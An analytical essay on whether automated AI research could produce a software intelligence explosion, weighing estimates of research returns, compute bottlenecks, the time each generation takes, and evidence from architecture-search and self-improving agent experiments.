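Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson made the best-known case for an explosion in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025). They argue that software progress could plausibly keep accelerating after full automation, even with hardware held constant. Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives their range for r as 1 to 4. They obtained this range by dividing growth rates, and Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho warn that this method probably overestimates r substantially for chess.

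Newer estimates have moved the centre a little without narrowing the range much:

| Evidence | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Chess programs | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Open-weight models, mainly the cost of running them | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

The last row is Tadepalli's own estimate. It relies mainly on the prices of a small set of open-weight models, combined with three estimates of training efficiency, and Tadepalli calls for better data on frontier models. On this evidence, efficiency on fixed tasks grew at a continuous rate of 0.92 a year (about 2.5-fold), while staff at frontier companies grew at 0.86 (about 2.4-fold). Dividing the first rate by the second gives 1.07.

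The language-model figure looks the most relevant and the most favourable to an explosion, but Chan and colleagues explain why it may be too high. Training compute grew rapidly over the same period, and some software improvements, such as the switch to transformers, pay off only at large scale. Part of the apparent return to research may therefore come from the added compute. The researchers also say the figure may be too low, partly because most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's initial training and counting paper authors is a crude way to measure labour.

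Most estimates of r concern the efficiency of training, but the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on how efficiently the finished model runs. Nobody knows whether research yields the same returns for both. An architecture can improve one while worsening the other. For example, ASI-Arch's finalists were slightly more accurate than DeltaNet but slower, so they could have raised quality while reducing the number of copies that fit on a chip.

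### More copies or better researchers

The simple model assumes that ten copies of a mediocre researcher can replace one very good one. Tadepalli points out that, if this were literally true, enough first-year computer science students would outdo Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. His own model separates efficiency, which determines how much AI labour there is, from capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do. An explosion requires both to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need humans slow down the rest, and if only capability improves, a fixed supply of AI labour has to cover more and more tasks.

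How much the human tasks slow research depends on how well extra work on one task can make up for a lack of work on another. Suppose AI can do 90% of the tasks and AI labour is unlimited. If no task can substitute for another, the human tasks limit research to 10 times its original output, as in Amdahl's law. At the degree of substitution Tadepalli assumes, the limit is about 370 times. Assumptions about substitution therefore matter as much as the share of tasks automated.

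Tadepalli measures capability with METR's time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that a model completes half the time. Given how long research-related tasks usually take, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that only people could do before. The returns for capability are estimated at 3.45, well above the required 1, though the 95% interval runs from 0.60 to 8.22. Both conditions hold in 49% of simulations that vary all the inputs. Tadepalli says this figure is not the probability of an explosion, because it depends on the ranges chosen for the inputs.

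The efficiency condition is more likely to fail, since efficiency has the lower returns in 80% of the simulations. Learning its true growth rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, compared with 24% for all the other inputs together. Better measurements of the gains from new architectures and kernels would therefore be unusually valuable. But the model leaves out the compute needed for experiments and training, and that need could prevent an explosion even if both conditions held.

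### When AI labour outgrows the chips

Research also needs computing to test ideas. To include it, economists replace R with a combination of labour L and research compute K, called a constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function:

R = [γK^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

The weight γ sets the importance of compute, and σ measures how easily labour can replace it. If σ is above 1, the two are substitutes, so researchers can make up for a shortage of chips by choosing experiments more carefully. If σ is below 1, ρ is negative, so L^ρ shrinks to zero as L grows without limit, and R approaches γ^(1/ρ) K. With K fixed, adding more AI researchers can't raise research effort above that value.

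Suppose that K and L both start at 1 and γ is one half. Increasing labour alone would then multiply research effort as follows:

| σ | Labour × 10 | Labour × 1,000 | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | no limit |
| 2 | 4.3 | 266 | no limit |

The first row is Amdahl's law with f = 0.5, since a σ of 0.5 turns the CES function into 1/R = 0.5/K + 0.5/L. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* finds that at the second row's ρ of −0.2, even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress only about 30-fold. That is a bottleneck in the economist's sense, because acceleration eventually stops, but people living through a 30-fold acceleration would probably still regard it as an explosion.

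Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate σ in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*. They used 27 observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over that period, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If compute and labour are good substitutes, companies should have responded by buying much more compute per employee, so the size of their response gives an estimate of σ.

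The answer depends on what counts as the second input. When Whitfill and Wu used the raw amount of research compute, σ was 2.58, which means that labour can easily replace compute. They then used the number of experiments that a company could run at nearly the size of its largest model, since each of these becomes more expensive as models grow, even while computing gets cheaper. This time σ was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their economic model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

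These two results have opposite implications for r. If σ is above 1, the usual condition for an explosion, r > 1, applies. If σ is exactly 1, labour's contribution is weighted by its share, 1 − γ, so (1 − γ)λ has to exceed β. If σ is below 1, growth can explode only if β is negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible, because human researchers alone would then be enough to cause an explosion.

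Neither estimate deserves much confidence. The staff numbers include people who do no research. Whitfill and Wu also assumed that every company used a third as much compute for research as for training in every year, based on one reported figure for OpenAI in 2024. They acknowledge that this amounts to assuming that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, which is a particular problem for the second estimate. The first estimate also depends on how they calculated the price of compute. When they used a different method, σ fell from 2.58 to 0.89, which is below 1, but not statistically significantly so.

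*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* later estimated that experiments used about 90% of OpenAI's research and training compute in 2024. That ratio is very different from one to three, although the two figures may define research differently. A constant error in the ratio would not affect σ, but a change in the ratio over the years would.

The two sides disagree mainly about whether useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models. Forethought points out that better algorithms have historically made experiments and training runs more efficient, so both could keep getting faster. Sceptics reply that a company spends the same efficiency gain on larger frontier models. If algorithms become twice as efficient, a frontier model and an experiment at that scale both use twice as much effective compute, so the number of experiments stays the same. Interconnects' *State of play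 of AI progress* argues more broadly that AI will become far better at writing code and finding bugs, but that the systems it works on will remain largely subject to the same constraints.

Architecture research may be especially vulnerable to this problem, because some designs help only in large networks. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* gives an extreme example in which capability is C = min(A, T) × T, where T is training compute. If T is 10, raising A from 5 to 10 doubles C from 50 to 100, but raising A from 10 to 20 has no effect until the company gets more chips. In that case, AI could invent excellent architectures that nobody yet had enough compute to use. The paper does not claim that the real world is this extreme, and researchers who knew that compute was fixed might look for designs that suit it.

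### The time each generation takes

The growth equation also assumes that every improvement immediately helps to find the next one. Under this assumption, A becomes infinite at a definite date if r stays above 1. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, explains how much that result depends on how long each round of the loop takes. In one of his examples, from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, AI researchers double the speed of the chips they run on. The first doubling takes two years, the next one year, then six months and so on, so infinitely many doublings would take only four years in total.

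If no doubling can take less than three months, the series becomes 24, 12, 6, 3, 3 and 3 months, and growth is an ordinary exponential after the fourth doubling. Growth could still be faster than exponential if each round brought a larger gain than the last, but Ord proves that A can't become infinite in finite time unless the length of the rounds shrinks towards zero.

Three months is realistic for a training run, since Chan and colleagues report that frontier runs can take at least that long. In their example with r at 1.39, the third doubling takes less time than one such run, and the ninth takes about two weeks. At that pace, with one training run per generation, each new model would have to be about 64 times as efficient as its predecessor. Companies could avoid some of the delay by repeatedly improving an existing model or by making training faster, but Chan and colleagues say it is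 unclear how much either can help.

Slow feedback is a serious disadvantage for self-designed architectures. An agent can use a new kernel or a change to its own scaffold within hours, although these faster changes tend to have the least room for further improvement. A new architecture usually helps the agent only after someone has trained a large model with it.

### Why assistance alone does not close the loop

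A one-time gain raises the level of A but doesn't change how A grows. At 4.5 months per doubling, cutting training time by 1% is equivalent to about two days of software progress. Even if AlphaEvolve's kernel took no time to run, the gain would be about 11 days. A company can accumulate many such gains, but each one requires new research.

Helping people do research has a larger effect, because it raises the rate of progress. Suppose AI makes researchers 2.5 times as productive, Kwa's central estimate for Anthropic in the spring. Suppose also that this multiplier, the staff and the chips then stay the same. With λ at 0.825 and β at 1, progress becomes 2.1 times as fast. But ideas keep getting harder to find, and by the time A has grown 2.1-fold, progress has slowed to its original pace. The company is still ahead of where it would have been, but its progress isn't accelerating.

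For acceleration to continue, better software has to produce more research effort. If that effort grows in proportion to A^ε, then ε is 1 when AI does all the research and smaller when people still do part of it. An explosion then requires εr > 1. With r at 1.39, each doubling of efficiency has to raise total research effort by at least 65%. With Tadepalli's 1.07, it has to raise effort by 91%, which leaves hardly any room for work that AI can't speed up. An explosion is therefore possible without full automation, but full automation doesn't guarantee one, because r may be below 1.

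*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* roughly estimates the strength of this loop. It assumes that r is 1 and estimates that tripling algorithmic efficiency adds about seven points to the Epoch Capabilities Index. For the next tripling to come as quickly, those seven points would have to triple research effort, so each point would have to raise effort by about 15%. For scale, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7.

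The actual figure seems to be lower. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released alongside Claude Code in February 2025. If AI's help with research grew from almost nothing to the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported, the gain per point is about 9%. With Kwa's 2.5-fold estimate, it is about 6%. Both figures are averages over a period in which the benefit was probably rising, so the latest models could be closer to the threshold. METR later found that the pace had doubled, but this doesn't settle whether the threshold has been reached, because AI companies were also adding staff and chips, and a self-sustaining acceleration has to continue without such additions.

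An agent that designs architectures on its own could raise ε, because it would do part of the work that people now do. A good architecture that an agent finds under close human direction can raise A by just as much as one it finds alone, but people will still be needed to find the next one.

### What architecture experiments could measure

The experiments on kernels, architectures and self-modification mostly report how much a system improved. With some changes, they could help to estimate the parameters that the forecasts depend on:

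| Measurement | What it would help to estimate |
|---|---|
| Chip capacity that the best kernels leave unused | How much A can still gain from kernels |
| Compute-equivalent gains of agents' designs at several sizes | The growth of A, and how much of it depends on training compute |
| The size of each new gain as a long search continues | β |
| Progress with 10 and with 100 agents, with and without more chips | λ and σ |
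| How well tests on small networks predict results in large ones | The compute that each experiment needs |
| Whether an improved agent makes better improvements than its predecessor | ε |

ASI-Arch gives no usable estimate of β. It found successful designs at a steady rate, which might suggest that ideas were not getting harder to find, but it counted designs that beat a fixed baseline and did not track whether the gains got smaller. Anthropic's weak-to-strong agents crowded into a few approaches, which is the kind of duplication that lowers λ.

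Amazon's kernel agents had to queue for GPUs, which suggests a low σ, at least until the team reorganised the testing. If agents could invent better small tests, like the short puzzles in Composer, they would ease the compute bottleneck directly, and that might help more than any single architecture they found.

The Darwin Gödel Machine provides the clearest evidence on ε, because its improved agents were better at making the next improvement. But those agents edited scaffolds, so the result doesn't give a value of ε for architecture research. No comparable experiment exists for architectures.

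### Fast research and slower organisations

Even a large r would describe only the pace of software improvement, and some researchers doubt that this pace will determine how quickly AI affects the world. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and take the automation of AI research seriously. But they argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on capability. They also see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones.

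Their position is compatible with an explosion in the growth model's narrow sense. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* includes a version of the model with two kinds of capability, one that helps improve algorithms and one that is useful in the rest of the economy. Algorithmic progress can accelerate even if only the first kind feeds back into improving algorithms. AI could therefore become extremely good at designing efficient networks while the wider benefits arrive slowly, because data for other tasks is scarce or results take months to judge.

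Review bottlenecks at Anthropic and in the vLLM project show that organisational limits can also affect the loop itself. According to the same paper, local opposition stopped at least 20 data centre projects in the United States in the first three months of 2026. If research needs more and more experimental compute, such delays would slow progress even in a company whose AI did all the research.
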